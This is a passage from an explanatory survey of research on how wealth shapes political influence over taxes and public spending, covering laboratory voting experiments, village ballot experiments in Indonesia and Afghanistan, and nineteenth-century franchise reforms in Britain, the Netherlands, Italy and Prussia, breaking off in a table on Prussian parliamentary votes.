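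Suppose an economist observes a tax of 20% in the invented economy. With a cost of taxation of τ²/2 and logarithmic satisfaction, parties would choose this rate if they counted each rich person as much as 4.4 other people. But if taxation costs twice as much, the ordinary median voter wants 20%, and if it costs three times as much, the poor want 20%. The economist can find a weight that fits any assumed cost, so the fit doesn't show that the rich have that weight.

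Brendler cites a general result by Jinhui Bai and Roger Lagunoff that any degree of wealth bias is consistent with any observed level of taxation, as long as people's preferences over the tax are single-peaked. To estimate the bias, an observer also needs to know those preferences, for instance from polls. Brendler takes them from the model instead, so any error in them leads to an error in the estimated bias.

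Probabilistic voting has the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues let the strength of party loyalty vary with wealth, and changing that relationship alone could move the predicted policy from no tax on wages to taxing only wages. They argue that the loyalties would be especially hard to measure, because any estimate would have to rely on the outcome of the vote, which the model is supposed to explain.

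Separate measurements of political influence would make these rules testable. Bachmann and Bai come closest to such a test. They fitted the bias to government purchases, then compared it with survey data on who gives to campaigns and found the two broadly in line. Brendler's bias looks too strong when compared with contribution data. Bénabou's data on the number of campaign contributors, from the last section, put the decisive person at the 74th percentile of income, while Brendler's estimate is between the 80th and the 90th. The two estimates might be closer if Bénabou's data included the size of contributions.

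Even good data on contributions measure how much people take part, not how far policy responds. Carroll and colleagues note that people in these models get their extra votes free, whereas real donors pay for influence. Loukas Karabarbounis takes another approach in a panel study of rich democracies, examining whose incomes redistribution follows over time. These methods all infer what people want from what they earn or own, but surveys find that a person's politics predicts their views on taxes better than their income does.

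## Laboratory votes and village governments

Economists who fit a model to a whole country have to guess how much influence each person has. In a laboratory, they can set the aggregation rule and everyone's income, then see whether people behave as the model predicts. Researchers have less control in villages, but they can sometimes change how a village makes a decision and see whose wishes prevail.

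### Voting on a tax in groups of five

Agranov and Palfrey (2015), in *Equilibrium tax rates and income redistribution*, turned the Meltzer–Richard model into a game for groups of five students. Each member has a wage w, chooses an amount of labour x between 0 and 25, earns wx and bears a cost of x²/2. A flat tax pays for an equal transfer, as in the original model. The students did no actual work but typed their choice of labour into a computer as a number, which the instructions called an "investment level".

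The two kinds of group differed only in their highest wage, which was 18 in the less unequal groups and 35 in the more unequal ones. The other four wages were 2, 6, 10 and 14, so the median was 10 in both. The table gives the tax rate that a selfish member would prefer.

| Wage | Preferred tax if the top wage is 18 | Preferred tax if the top wage is 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 62% |
| 6 | 54% | 59% |
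| 10 (median) | 28% | 53% |
| 14 | 0% | 37% |
| Highest | 0% | 0% |

In a large population with the same cost of work, the Meltzer–Richard formula (m − 1)/(2m − 1) would give the median voter a preferred rate of 20% in the first case and 40% in the second. The rates are higher in a group of five mainly because each member gets back a fifth of their own tax, so the tax discourages work less.

The experiment involved 228 students in Los Angeles, who earned about $32 each for two hours. For the first ten rounds, the experimenters imposed tax rates between 5% and 90% so that the students could learn how everyone responded. In the next ten rounds, the groups chose the rate. In some sessions, each member proposed a rate and the median proposal became the tax. In others, two more students ran for election, each proposing a rate, and earned money only if they won.

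The less unequal groups chose an average tax of 26%, and the more unequal ones chose 50%, close to the predicted rates of 28% and 53%. The voting procedure made no reliable difference. Elections between candidates led to an average tax of 27% in the less unequal groups and 54% in the more unequal ones, compared with 26% and 47% when members proposed rates directly.

When the median proposal automatically becomes the tax, the median's influence is built into the experiment. The result then shows that people propose rates close to the ones that would benefit them most. The elections are a stronger test of the median-voter rule because the candidates had to find the median voter's preferred rate themselves.

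Results also varied considerably around the averages. The member with the median wage made the median proposal only a little more than half the time, and the theory accounts for only 28% of the variation in tax rates between groups.

When the tax rose, most students reduced their labour about as much as the theory predicts, but those with a wage of 35 chose nearly three units less than would have earned them the most. This cut total income in the more unequal groups to 818 tokens, against a predicted 899. Agranov and Palfrey have no explanation, since neither selfishness nor concern for others would lead someone to work so little.

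Agranov and Palfrey also estimated how much the students cared about other people's payoffs and found values at or near zero. This counts against the idea that voters' dislike of inequality raises taxes, at least in this setting, where the experimenters assigned the wages. They cite an experiment by Durante, Putterman and van der Weele in which people wanted much less redistribution when incomes depended on performance in a task than when they depended on luck. Views about fairness may therefore matter more when people think the rich have earned their money.

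### Paying the candidates

If taxation has no cost, the median-voter rule predicts a 100% tax, as in the invented economy. In *Political Quid Pro Quo Agreements*, Großer, Reuben and Tymula tested whether money could lower the tax rate in a game with costless taxes. Each group had four voters. One had an income of 130 points and the others had 10 each, so a 100% tax would leave everyone with 40. Two candidates each proposed a tax and could respond to the other's proposal before the vote. The winner earned a bonus of 20 points.

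In half the rounds, the rich voter could first give points to one or both candidates. The candidates could keep the points whatever tax they then proposed, and everyone in the group saw the payments. In some sessions the 217 students met new people every round, and in others the same group stayed together for 15 rounds with payments and 15 without.

A selfish candidate in a single election has no reason to repay the rich voter, because the higher tax wins. But if the group stays together, a candidate who keeps taxes low may get more money in the next round.

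| Average winning tax | No payments allowed | Payments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New people every round | 98% | 98% |
| Same group throughout | 97% | 86% |

When the groups kept changing, rich voters paid each candidate about 8 points per round on average and got almost nothing in return. They ended up with 26 points, but would have had 40 if they had paid nothing.

The 17 groups that stayed together were of two types. In ten, payments were small and the winning tax averaged at least 90%. In the other seven, each candidate received more than 5 points in an average round, and the winning tax averaged between 33% and 84%.

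In those seven groups, each poor voter ended up with 31 points instead of 40, the rich voter with 43 instead of 40, and each candidate with about 47 instead of 35. Of the 27 points the three poor voters lost, the rich voter gained only 3 and the two candidates gained 24. When politicians can take the money and do nothing, an elite may have to give them most of the gain.

Across all 17 groups, each extra point paid to a candidate was associated with a tax about 2.9 percentage points lower. The rich voter would only have broken even if the reduction had been 2.2 percentage points per point paid, and the rich voter and the two candidates would have shared the gain equally if it had been 3.3.

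Payments didn't change how people voted. When the candidates proposed different taxes, the one with the higher tax almost always won. The rich voter therefore needed both candidates to propose a low tax, so that the poor majority could not vote for a higher one. This happened in groups where a candidate who had seen the other propose a lower tax lowered their own proposal in the next round. Candidates responded less to payments towards the end of the session, when they had little future money to lose.

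The experiment resembles models of captured democracy in which an elite pays to control every party's agenda, except that in those models the payments always succeed. Its results suggest that long relationships between donors and politicians matter more than single payments.

Having only one rich voter also makes capture easier in one respect, because there is no free-rider problem. In another experiment, Großer and Reuben allowed several people on each of two opposing sides to pay the candidates. Großer and colleagues report that these payments started at meaningful levels and then fell rapidly, partly because people left the paying to others.

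Candidates can also favour a few voters without any payments. In *Pork barrel politics, voter turnout, and inequality* (Großer and Giertz, 2024), candidates compete by promising parts of a budget to particular voters, and voting costs something. Candidates promised larger favours to fewer people when voting was voluntary than when it was compulsory. This made incomes more unequal, although the voters were otherwise identical.

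Laboratory experiments can't show which rule best describes a state. Participants know each other's incomes and receive the transfer that the rules promise, whereas a real voter may doubt that the money will ever arrive. In a group of five, a single vote often decides the result, so participants have reason to think about it. The rich participant can't dismiss anybody or move money abroad, and the poor ones can't organise a party. Agranov and Palfrey say they are reluctant to make "grand claims" about mass electorates. The experiments do show that people can work out which tax benefits them and vote for it. If a real majority with incomes below the mean gets little redistribution, the difficulty of working this out is unlikely to be the reason.

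### Ballots and meetings in Indonesia

Village governments handle real money, most of which comes from higher levels of government or foreign donors. They mainly decide how to spend it, and according to the theory of local capture, an elite would have its influence over those decisions.

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 Indonesian villages in a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. Each village proposed two small projects, such as a road or a well, one chosen by the whole village and the other by its women. Villages normally chose projects at public meetings, which drew an average of 48 people from a population of 2,200. Most attendees were officials, neighbourhood heads and representatives of village groups.

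Olken randomly assigned 17 of the villages to choose both projects by ballot instead. On average 807 people voted, or 79% of those eligible. Each village's hamlets drew up the list of possible projects the same way whether villagers made the final choice by ballot or at a meeting.

| Type of project chosen | General, meeting | General, ballot | Women's, meeting | Women's, ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
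| Road or bridge | 61% | 59% | 32% | 47% |
| Water or sanitation | 13% | 12% | 26% | 35% |
| Irrigation | 19% | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| Other | 6% | 6% | 13% | 6% |

The ballot made almost no difference to the type of general project chosen. Differences for women's projects were larger but not statistically reliable, and with only 49 villages the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

For most villagers, a project's location mattered more than its type. Hamlets can be one or two kilometres apart, and people told Olken that they would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite one too far away to use. Under the ballot, women's projects were more likely to be in poorer hamlets, which suggests that poorer women had gained influence. But the type of project moved closer to what village and hamlet heads wanted. The ballot changed who made the final choice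 but not who controlled the proposals. Olken's explanation is that leaders had more say over what poorer hamlets proposed, and poorer women then voted for a project near them even if it was not the type they would have chosen.

One possible reason for the small effects is that the meetings were already choosing what people wanted, which would have left little elite capture for a ballot to remove. Roads and bridges made up 64% of the general projects, and 64% of men named one of them as their first choice. For women's projects the figures were 37% and 38%.

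Another possibility is that leaders found a way around the ballot. One village head had planned to use the meeting to send a project to a hamlet whose support he needed in the next election. When the village had to hold a ballot, he persuaded another hamlet to vote for the same project by promising to lobby the district government for a road there later. Olken suggests that men in village politics can make such deals because they work with each other year after year. Women took part less regularly, which may be why the ballot had more effect on their projects.

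The ballot had a much larger effect on opinion. The share of people who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in villages with a ballot, and the share satisfied with the programme was 13 points higher. More people also said they would contribute labour, money or materials. The effects were about as large when Olken compared villages that had chosen similar projects in similar places. For the women's project, only women, who had been allowed to vote on it, were clearly more satisfied.

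People therefore seem to value taking part, even when it doesn't change the result. But Olken collected the answers before anyone knew which projects would get funding, so the answers don't show that people benefited more. Satisfaction is also a poor sign that elite capture has ended, since it rose even where the choice of project stayed the same.

### Ballots and meetings in Afghanistan

Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, ran a similar experiment in 250 Afghan villages and found that ballots did reduce the influence of local elites. A national programme gave the villages an average of about $30,000 each for projects such as wells, canals and generators. To receive the money, a village had to elect a council with equal numbers of men and women. Beath and colleagues estimate that about 40% of council members, and 70% of council heads, already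 belonged to the village elite.

Half of the villages chose their projects by secret ballot. In the other half, the council called an open meeting and then chose the projects itself. Before the programme began, interviewers asked ordinary men, male leaders and prominent women how they would spend a grant, so the researchers could check whose wishes each village followed.

At the meetings, male leaders' preferences affected which projects the village chose and which it built first, but they had no detectable effect under the ballot. Ordinary men's preferences counted under both procedures. Projects chosen by ballot were farther from the village headman's house than those chosen at meetings.

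Observers attended some of the village meetings. An average of 143 villagers came, but they mostly listened. About half of the council members gave an opinion, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the other women. In 35% of the meetings, the observers judged that the council alone had chosen the project.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. When the researchers simply counted how often a village's choices included the male leaders' favourite project, the difference between ballots and meetings was statistically reliable only for the project the village built first.

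Leaders might want different projects because they know more about which ones will work, in which case reducing their influence could hurt everyone. The researchers argue against this explanation because villagers were less satisfied with their leaders and the local economy where the chosen projects matched the elite's wishes. That comparison wasn't randomized, however, and villages where the elite gets its way may differ in other respects. The ballots reduced the elite's influence and villagers liked them, but the 2017 article reports no systematic evidence that projects chosen by ballot had a greater impact on average.

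In the World Bank's *Can Direct Democracy Work in Rural Afghanistan?*, Enikolopov and Christia give two reasons why their results differ from Olken's. Each Afghan village in the sample was a single hamlet, so people argued about the type of project rather than its location. Indonesian villages also received money regularly, which let groups take turns, while Afghan villagers had no firm promise of a second grant. Both reasons are consistent with the evidence, but the two experiments also differed in size and in the kind of meeting they compared with a ballot, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

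### How much aid local elites take

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, estimated how much elite capture reduces the welfare gains from Indonesian programmes that give aid to poor households. They combined a field experiment that varied how much influence local elites had with data on existing programmes. Relatives of people in formal leadership positions were more likely to receive benefits from some programmes, but ending this entirely would raise the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1%.

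In the 2013 version of the study, Alatas and colleagues explain why the loss is so small. Formal leaders and their relatives made up at most 15% of the population and were at most about 8 percentage points more likely to get aid than other people, so at most about 1.2% of the population received aid because of their connections. Leaders and their relatives were also only 9% richer than everyone else, so giving the same money to other households would not have reached people in much greater need.

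Elites in the tax models are far richer than the village leaders in the Indonesian study, so its result applies to places where village leaders live much like their neighbours.

The 2013 version also found that capture happened when officials handed out the benefits, not when the village decided who should be on the list. If so, changing how the list is drawn up, for example by holding a ballot, would do little to stop capture.

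The estimate covers only aid that reached the village and went to the wrong people. An elite can do more harm by keeping a programme out of the village altogether, and lists of recipients don't record that harm.

### Landowners in Maharashtra

Anderson, Francois and Kotwal (2015), in *Clientelism in Indian Villages*, describe an elite of this second kind. They surveyed villages in rural Maharashtra, a state in western India where the Marathas, a powerful landowning caste, dominate many villages. Local elections there looked healthy, with open contests, honest counting and high turnout. But where Marathas owned most of the land, village governments did less to bring in programmes that would have helped the poor majority.

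Anderson and colleagues explain this by an exchange in which poor households, who depend on landowners for work and for help in bad times, support the landowners' candidates in return. The landowners gain because they can limit public programmes, such as guaranteed employment, that would give workers an alternative and push up wages. The elite in Acemoglu's model also wants cheap labour, but here the poor majority has de jure power and the landowners have only de facto power.

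A secret ballot would not necessarily help in these villages, because voting for the landlord's candidate may be the best option for a household whose only insurance is its landlord. A survey would record that vote as a free choice. The evidence from these villages is weaker than the evidence from the experiments, because land was not distributed between castes at random, and villages where Marathas own most of it may differ in other ways that also affect public programmes.

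### Mayors from the old regime

Officials, like landowners, can have de facto power. Under President Soeharto, who ruled Indonesia from the mid-1960s until 1998, the army, the police and a local official vetted candidates for village head. Olken notes that village heads had to help Soeharto's party win general elections, and that handing out cash for votes was common. By 2005, only 22% of the heads in Olken's villages had served under Soeharto, and most of those had since won a free election. This may be another reason the meetings there showed so little capture.

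Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann (2017), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture*, studied the effects of keeping old-regime officials in office. After Soeharto fell, Indonesia's district mayors could finish their terms before new leaders replaced them. Because the terms had started in different years, some districts kept their old mayors longer than others. The timing was unrelated to how democratic or well governed a district was, so comparing the districts comes close to a random experiment.

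Districts that kept a Soeharto-era mayor for longer had worse governance and less political competition years later, and their old elite held on to more of its power. The proposed explanation is that the extra time let the old elite establish itself in the new system before it had to compete for office. The franchise and the electoral law were the same in all the districts, so they can't account for the difference.

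## Widening the vote in Britain and Europe

Parliament changed Britain's electoral law in several steps during the nineteenth century, so Britain is the usual test case for both the median-voter account and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites widen the vote to avoid a revolt.

### Four reforms

The figures for the first three reforms come from Aidt, Winer and Zhang's *Franchise Extension and Fiscal Structure in the United Kingdom 1820-1913* (2020).

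| Reform | Who gained the vote | Share who could vote, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Men with property above a set value | 2–3% to 4–6% of the English population |
| 1867 | Householders in towns, and lodgers who paid £10 a year in rent | Under 1 million to about 2 million of the 7 million men in England and Wales |
| 1884 | The same groups in the countryside, including farm labourers | 36% to 64% of men |
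| 1918 | All other men, and women over 30 who met a property test | Nearly all men and most women |

No woman could vote for Parliament before 1918, so even after 1884 the electorate was less than a third of all adults. Women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

Voters declared their choice in public until the Ballot Act of 1872 made voting secret. In 1883 Parliament made bribing voters a crime and tightened the limits on campaign spending.

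The threat of revolt was real in 1866 and 1867, when supporters of a wider vote fought with police in Hyde Park. The evidence on 1832 is more mixed. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck studied how members of Parliament voted on that year's reform and found that it had some popular support, but they found only limited evidence that economic development leads to democracy.

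### National taxes and the price of bread

Central government taxes and spending in Britain each fell from about 10% of GDP in 1820 to about 6% in 1875, even though the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867 had widened the vote. Both then rose to about 8% by 1913. The median-voter model predicts that government's share of the economy should have grown after each reform, because a poorer decisive voter wants higher taxes.

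The mix of taxes changed more than the amount collected. In 1820, taxes on goods and trade, which take a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's, raised about eight times as much as direct taxes on land, property and income. By 1913 the two kinds raised about the same.

The first big shift came in 1842, when the prime minister, Robert Peel, brought back the income tax to close a deficit and pay for lower tariffs on industrial goods. The rate was 2.9%, and people earning less than about £150 a year were exempt. Aidt and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 150,000 of at least 650,000 voters earned more than that. Most voters could therefore support the tax knowing that they wouldn't pay it, as the median-voter rule predicts. However, most voters were far richer than the typical worker, and Peel wanted a tax system that treated the classes evenly.

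The repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 also changed who was taxed. The laws had put tariffs on imported grain since 1815, which raised the price of bread and landowners' rents. Suppose that in the invented economy a tariff adds 1 to everyone's yearly spending on bread, three-quarters of the grain is home-grown, and the ten rich people own all the land. The tariff costs a poor person 5% of their income. The government collects 25 and the landowners receive the other 75 in higher rents, so each rich person gains 6.5 after paying for their own bread. Tax statistics would include the tax cut of 25 from repeal but not the 75 that landowners lost.

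Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had raised landowners' income, in 1846, when few workers could vote. This was 14 years after one reform of the vote and 21 years before the next, so a poorer electorate can't be the immediate cause. Peel had to overcome opposition within his own Conservative party, and manufacturers, whose workers needed cheap food, had different interests from landowners. Models with a single elite leave out this conflict. The 1832 reform may still have helped, because it moved seats from nearly empty "rotten boroughs" to industrial cities.

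From 1853, William Gladstone, first as chancellor and later as prime minister, set budget rules that kept spending low and divided the tax burden between the classes. The rules lasted about forty years, through the reforms that widened the vote in 1867 and 1884. They broke down after 1894, when the government introduced higher rates of tax on larger estates. In 1906 it decided to tax earned income less heavily than unearned income, and in 1909 it introduced an extra tax on the highest incomes. The first state old-age pensions began in the same years. We would expect a poorer decisive voter to favour these changes, but they came 10 to 25 years after the 1884 reform, and the Boer War of 1899–1902 had already raised the income tax to 6%.

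One reason for a delay may be that elected politicians didn't fully control the budget. The unelected House of Lords, which included many large landowners, could veto tax bills until 1911. Landowners also had power over voters in practice. In 1865, two-thirds of the members of Parliament for county seats ran unopposed, and tenants generally voted the same way as their landlord. The government's share of GDP stopped falling within a few years of the secret ballot, which fits this explanation, but slower economic growth would also have stopped the fall.

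Some effects of a wider vote don't appear in budgets. English employers could prosecute workers under the Master and Servant laws, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that Parliament repealed these laws only after giving workers the vote.

### Did the vote drive the budget?

Britain's economy, empire and tax offices all changed while the vote widened, so timing alone can't show what caused what. Aidt and colleagues therefore used a method developed by the economist Kevin Hoover, which looks for sudden breaks in each data series.

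Suppose the share of people who can vote determines taxes, and taxes have no effect on that share. A reform act that suddenly raises the share should then make taxes jump too, without changing the relationship between the two. A new tax law that suddenly changes taxes should break that relationship but leave the share unchanged. Finding both patterns at dates when historians know such laws passed is good evidence that the vote affects taxes. The method shows the direction of an effect but not its size.

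Aidt and colleagues first removed the effects of wars and of growth in income per head, then tested four measures of the national budget. Only spending as a share of GDP passed the first test, behaving around the 1884 reform as if the wider vote had raised it. Tax revenue did not, and the result for spending disappeared once they allowed for interest rates on government debt. The second pattern was more reliable, because neither the start nor the end of Gladstone's rules affected who could vote. They found no compelling evidence that a wider vote led to more redistribution.

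This is weaker evidence against the median-voter account than it appears. The 1867 reform doubled the electorate, but once the researchers had removed the effects of war and income growth, most of their tests could not detect it in the data on voters. These tests could also have missed the reform's effect on taxes.

### Who sat in Parliament after 1867

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that party advantage can't explain the 1867 reform. A Conservative government passed it, but most of the new voters were in the towns, where the Liberals were strong, and the Liberals won the next election. If the Conservatives knew the reform would hurt them, fear of unrest better explains why they passed it.

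Berlinski and Dewan (2010), in *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote*, tested whether the new voters helped the Liberals. Between 1865 and 1868 the number of registered voters grew by 152% in the towns and 47% in the counties, but some towns gained far more than others. Berlinski and Dewan compared the changes in election results across 113 towns whose boundaries and number of seats stayed the same. The table gives the estimated effect of doubling a town's electorate, in percentage points.

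| Outcome | Effect of doubling the electorate |
|---|---|
| Share of seats that no one contested | −22 |
| Liberal share of seats | −4, not reliably different from zero |
| Liberal share of votes | +4, not reliably different from zero |
| Turnout | −7 |

More Liberals stood where the electorate grew more, so voters had more choice, but the party won no more seats there. The Liberal victory of 1868 seems to have come from a national swing. The wider franchise itself apparently did the Conservatives little harm, which weakens the argument that they acted against their own interests. Disraeli, who steered the reform through Parliament, may have been right that many working men would vote Conservative.

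The new voters may still have influenced policy. In Downs's model, both parties move towards the new median voter, so policy can change a great deal while each party's share of the vote stays the same. Berlinski and Dewan looked for such a move in MPs' votes on a proposal to abolish church rates, a local property tax that supported the established church. MPs whose towns were about to gain the most voters were no more likely to change their vote. However, this was a single issue, and the MPs voted before they had faced the new electorate.

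### Town councils and the cost of sewers

Local government provides a better test because there were many towns, each with its own budget and electorate. Town councils paid for water, sewers and streets. They got half or more of their revenue from the rates, a tax on property, while grants from central government never exceeded 5% of the budget. Separate boards ran poor relief and, from 1870, state elementary schools.

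Any man who had paid rates on his home for two and a half years could in principle vote for the council, but many could not because they moved too often, shared a house or paid their rates through a landlord. An 1869 law cut the qualifying period to one year and gave the vote to unmarried women who paid rates. On average, 36% of men could vote in 1865, though the share ranged from 11% to 82% between towns. By 1871 the average was 57%.

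Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008), in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, used these differences to study spending in up to 75 towns in 1868, 1871 and 1886. Historians describe a struggle between "sanitarists", mostly wealthy manufacturers and professionals who wanted clean water and sewers, and "economists", shopkeepers and small landlords who wanted low rates. The two groups had good reason to disagree, because the rates took a smaller share of income from the rich than from the lower middle class.

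In the paper's model, every taxpayer pays the same amount and business owners benefit from sewers in proportion to the size of their business. In a town with 10 wealthy owners, 30 middle-class owners and 60 workers, £100 of sewers costs each wealthy owner £10 if only the wealthy pay and vote. If the middle class also pays and votes, the cost falls to £2.50 each, but middle-class voters are now the majority. They want less spending than the wealthy did if a wealthy owner's business is more than four times the size of theirs, because they get less than a quarter of the benefit for a quarter of the cost. Once workers can vote, spending rises again. Workers in the model earn higher wages in a healthier town and their landlords pay the rates, but they can't afford to stand for the council themselves, so they vote for wealthy candidates.

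The data fit this U-shaped pattern: spending fell as the vote widened to about 40% of men and rose after that. In the simplest estimate, widening the vote from 20% to 40% of men cut yearly spending by £140 per thousand inhabitants, about a third of the average in 1868. Another version, which allows for different trends in each county, puts the fall at £438, more than the average town spent. The U shape is therefore more certain than the size of the fall, and even the shape may depend on a few towns. In 1871, among 21 large towns, the seven with the widest vote spent £688 per thousand inhabitants, the middle seven £320 and the seven with the narrowest £467. Without Bradford and Leeds, which were spending heavily, the figure for the group with the widest vote drops to £356.

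Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, found almost the reverse with more data. Using yearly accounts from 150 towns between 1867 and 1900, Chapman compared each town with itself as its electorate changed. Taxes and spending both rose until about half of the men could vote, then fell. At the widest franchises, spending was up to 25% lower than at the peak, and tax receipts up to 15% lower. After the reforms of 1869, about three-quarters of the towns were past the peak.

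Chapman's explanation is that poor people need the extra money more than they need sewers. Suppose that each person in the invented economy needs 10 to survive, and that satisfaction is the logarithm of what they have left above that plus a quarter of the logarithm of public spending. If a flat tax pays for the spending and has no other cost, the poor want a tax of 10% and the middle group wants 13%. Both groups benefit equally from the sewers, but the tax cuts further into the little that the poor have left. (The rich would want 19%, so this example accounts only for the falling part of Chapman's curve. To account for the rising part, the rich would need a reason to want less than the middle class, such as paying more for the same benefit.)

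A second test isolates the effect of poor voters by comparing towns that gained more of them from the reforms of 1869 to 1878 with towns that did not. Taxes and spending grew more slowly in the towns that gained poor voters. National laws caused these gains, so a town's own spending plans are unlikely to explain them.

Both studies find that widening the vote can cut spending, but Aidt and colleagues attribute the cuts to middle-class taxpayers, while Chapman attributes them to the poor. Chapman repeated the earlier analysis and puts the difference down to its smaller sample. Chapman also let the data determine the shape of the curve, whereas Aidt and colleagues fitted a curve that could bend only once. Chapman's result therefore deserves more weight, at least for towns where most men already had the vote. Few towns in either study had an electorate as narrow as the one that elected Parliament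 before 1867, so neither provides much evidence about the first steps away from rule by the rich.

Neither result fits a simple story of elite capture. If the wealthy had been blocking sewers to keep their taxes low, a wider vote should have led to more spending. The findings also count against Lizzeri and Persico's theory that elites widened the vote to get more public goods. Towns everywhere were spending more on these goods, and average spending per inhabitant more than doubled between 1868 and 1886, but the towns that added poor voters increased their spending less. The spending mattered because sanitation contributed significantly to the fall in death rates.

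### Poor relief after 1894

Voters who oppose spending on sewers may still support cash payments. Until 1894, owners of valuable property had extra votes in elections to the boards that ran poor relief. A reform that year gave each household one vote and made the ballot secret. Chapman (2018) found that the reform reduced town spending on water supply and other infrastructure, compared with towns that already had a more democratic system. The effect was strongest where middle-class voters had previously been in control.

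By contrast, opening the Poor Law boards to poorer voters raised spending on relief, according to a more recent finding by Chapman reported in Machielsen and van Besouw's preliminary paper *Dynamics of Democratization* (2026).

These results are the best British evidence that the reform gave the decisive vote to a poorer voter. Spending rose on transfers that voters could receive and fell on pipes that their taxes would have paid for. A study that added the two kinds of spending together might find no effect of the reform.

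### The rest of Europe

The effect of widening the vote is harder to isolate in studies of several countries, because countries that widened it also tended to grow richer and build better tax offices. Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova (2006), in *Democracy comes to Europe*, studied 12 countries between 1830 and 1938 and found that widening the vote changed what governments bought more than how much they spent. Spending shifted towards services that benefit individuals, such as schooling and health care. This fits a model in which the decisive voter is poorer and cares more about what the budget buys than about its size.

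The evidence on taxes is mixed. In a 2009 study, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that widening the vote raised the share of direct taxes, including income tax, only in countries where taxes were cheap to collect. In the tax model, a poor voter doesn't gain from an income tax if collecting it uses up too much of the revenue. They also found that countries with a wider vote adopted the income tax later, which is the opposite of what the median-voter rule predicts. This may be because governments needed landowners' support to introduce the tax.

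The idea that fear of revolt led to reform has better support. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each government felt. They chose this measure because a revolt abroad is unlikely to result from a government's own plans for the vote. Governments were more likely to widen the vote when there was unrest nearby. They also found some evidence that war led to reform.

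Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also requires a second step, in which the new voters raise taxes and transfers. In 2013, Aidt and Jensen used the threat of revolution to estimate how much widening the vote affected the size of government. They found a small increase, though in some cases governments shrank. Their method assumes that the threat affected budgets only through the vote, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a frightened elite can also respond with temporary transfers. The estimate may therefore include spending that governments would have used to buy off a revolt anyway, so the vote's effect may have been even smaller.

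The Dutch reform of 1896 comes closer to an experiment. It gave the vote to men over 25 who met certain tax, rent or income requirements, which differed between municipalities. A man could qualify with an income of 450 guilders a year in the provincial city of 's-Hertogenbosch, but needed only 325 in the small town of Besoijen. The government had divided municipalities into nine classes so crudely that one provincial authority called the list "strikingly incorrect", and similar places ended up with different numbers of new voters.

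Machielsen and van Besouw found that by 1903, total spending was about 6.8% lower in municipalities where the classification had added more voters. Spending on schooling and poor relief did not change reliably. They attribute the fall to lower costs of administration and tax collection, since the new voters were mostly middle-class taxpayers who had to pay those costs. Their estimates don't fully support this, because spending in those two categories fell by only about 13 guilders per person, while total spending fell by 171. But the direction of the effect agrees with the English evidence that taxpayers who gain the vote may use it to lower their own bills.

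Italy's 1912 reform fits the idea of captured democracy, since widening the vote did little to change who governed. The electorate grew from about three million to more than eight million men, while the electoral districts stayed the same. The political economist Valentino Larcinese compared districts that gained many voters with districts that gained fewer. He found that the new voters on average supported different parties from the old ones, but that this led to no major change in who sat in parliament. The Catholic Church had secretly arranged for its followers to support Liberal candidates who promised to protect its interests, which helped the existing politicians keep their seats in 1913.

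## Votes weighted by tax payments in Prussia and Sweden

In nineteenth-century Prussia and rural Sweden, the law gave more votes to people who paid more tax. Researchers can therefore observe a wealth-weighted rule directly, whereas economists who model US taxes must infer one from the budget. Both countries had two rich groups, landowners and the owners of new industries, who wanted different things from the government.

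### Prussia's three classes

From 1850 to 1918, men aged 24 or over who had paid tax in the previous year could vote for the lower house of Prussia's parliament, but their votes did not count equally. In *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise*, Becker and Hornung (2020) describe how officials ranked the voters in each municipality by the direct taxes they paid and divided them into three classes. The first class consisted of the highest taxpayers, who together paid a third of the revenue. The voters who paid the next third formed the second class, and everyone else formed the third. Each class chose a third of the district's delegates, who then elected the members of parliament. Only direct taxes counted, so the taxes a poor family paid on the goods it bought did not affect its voter's class.

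If the invented economy had a flat income tax and used this rule, the classes would look like this.

| Class | Members | Share of tax | Share of delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 rich | 37% | One third |
| Second | 3 rich, 30 middle | 34% | One third |
| Third | 25 middle, 35 poor | 29% | One third |

A first-class vote counts almost nine times as much as a third-class vote, but the tax is still 40%. The first class sends delegates who want no tax and the third sends delegates who want 60%, so the middle group, which dominates the second class, has the deciding votes. With one vote per dollar of income, the tax would be zero.

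The rich would gain control if they paid tax at twice the rate of everyone else. Five of them would fill the first class and the other five the second, so the ten would choose two-thirds of the delegates. Under this rule, taxing the rich more heavily also gives them more votes.

Real districts could be more unequal than this. On average, the first class had less than 5% of voters, and each of their votes had about 17.5 times the weight of a third-class vote. In one ward in Belgard, in rural Pomerania, the first and second classes had two voters each and the third had 160. The richest man in the third class paid 102 thalers in tax, about 40 times the average for the others, but his vote counted no more than theirs.

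A voter's class also depended on how much tax his neighbours paid. In 1903 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, had to vote in the third class because he lived in the richest ward in Berlin.

Voters in the wards chose delegates by a show of hands, so employers could see how their workers voted. In the older Prussian provinces, turnout was 57% in the first class and 24% in the third.

### How members of parliament voted

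Historians have generally seen this system as a tool of the Junkers, the conservative landowners of eastern Prussia. Becker and Hornung tested this view with all 329 roll-call votes in the lower house between 1867 and 1903. They used an algorithm that places members who often voted the same way close together, which produced a scale from conservative to liberal. German liberals of the time wanted free markets and low taxes, not redistribution.

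Members from districts with more unequal votes were more liberal. Those from very unequal districts (the 90th percentile) were about 20% further towards the liberal end of the scale than those from fairly equal ones (the 10th). Unequal landownership had the opposite effect. Becker and Hornung argue that industry created a few very large incomes, whose owners then filled the first class and could easily agree on a candidate. The link was stronger where large firms were common, which supports this explanation.

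They also looked closely at five important votes.

| Issue | Liberal position | Result |
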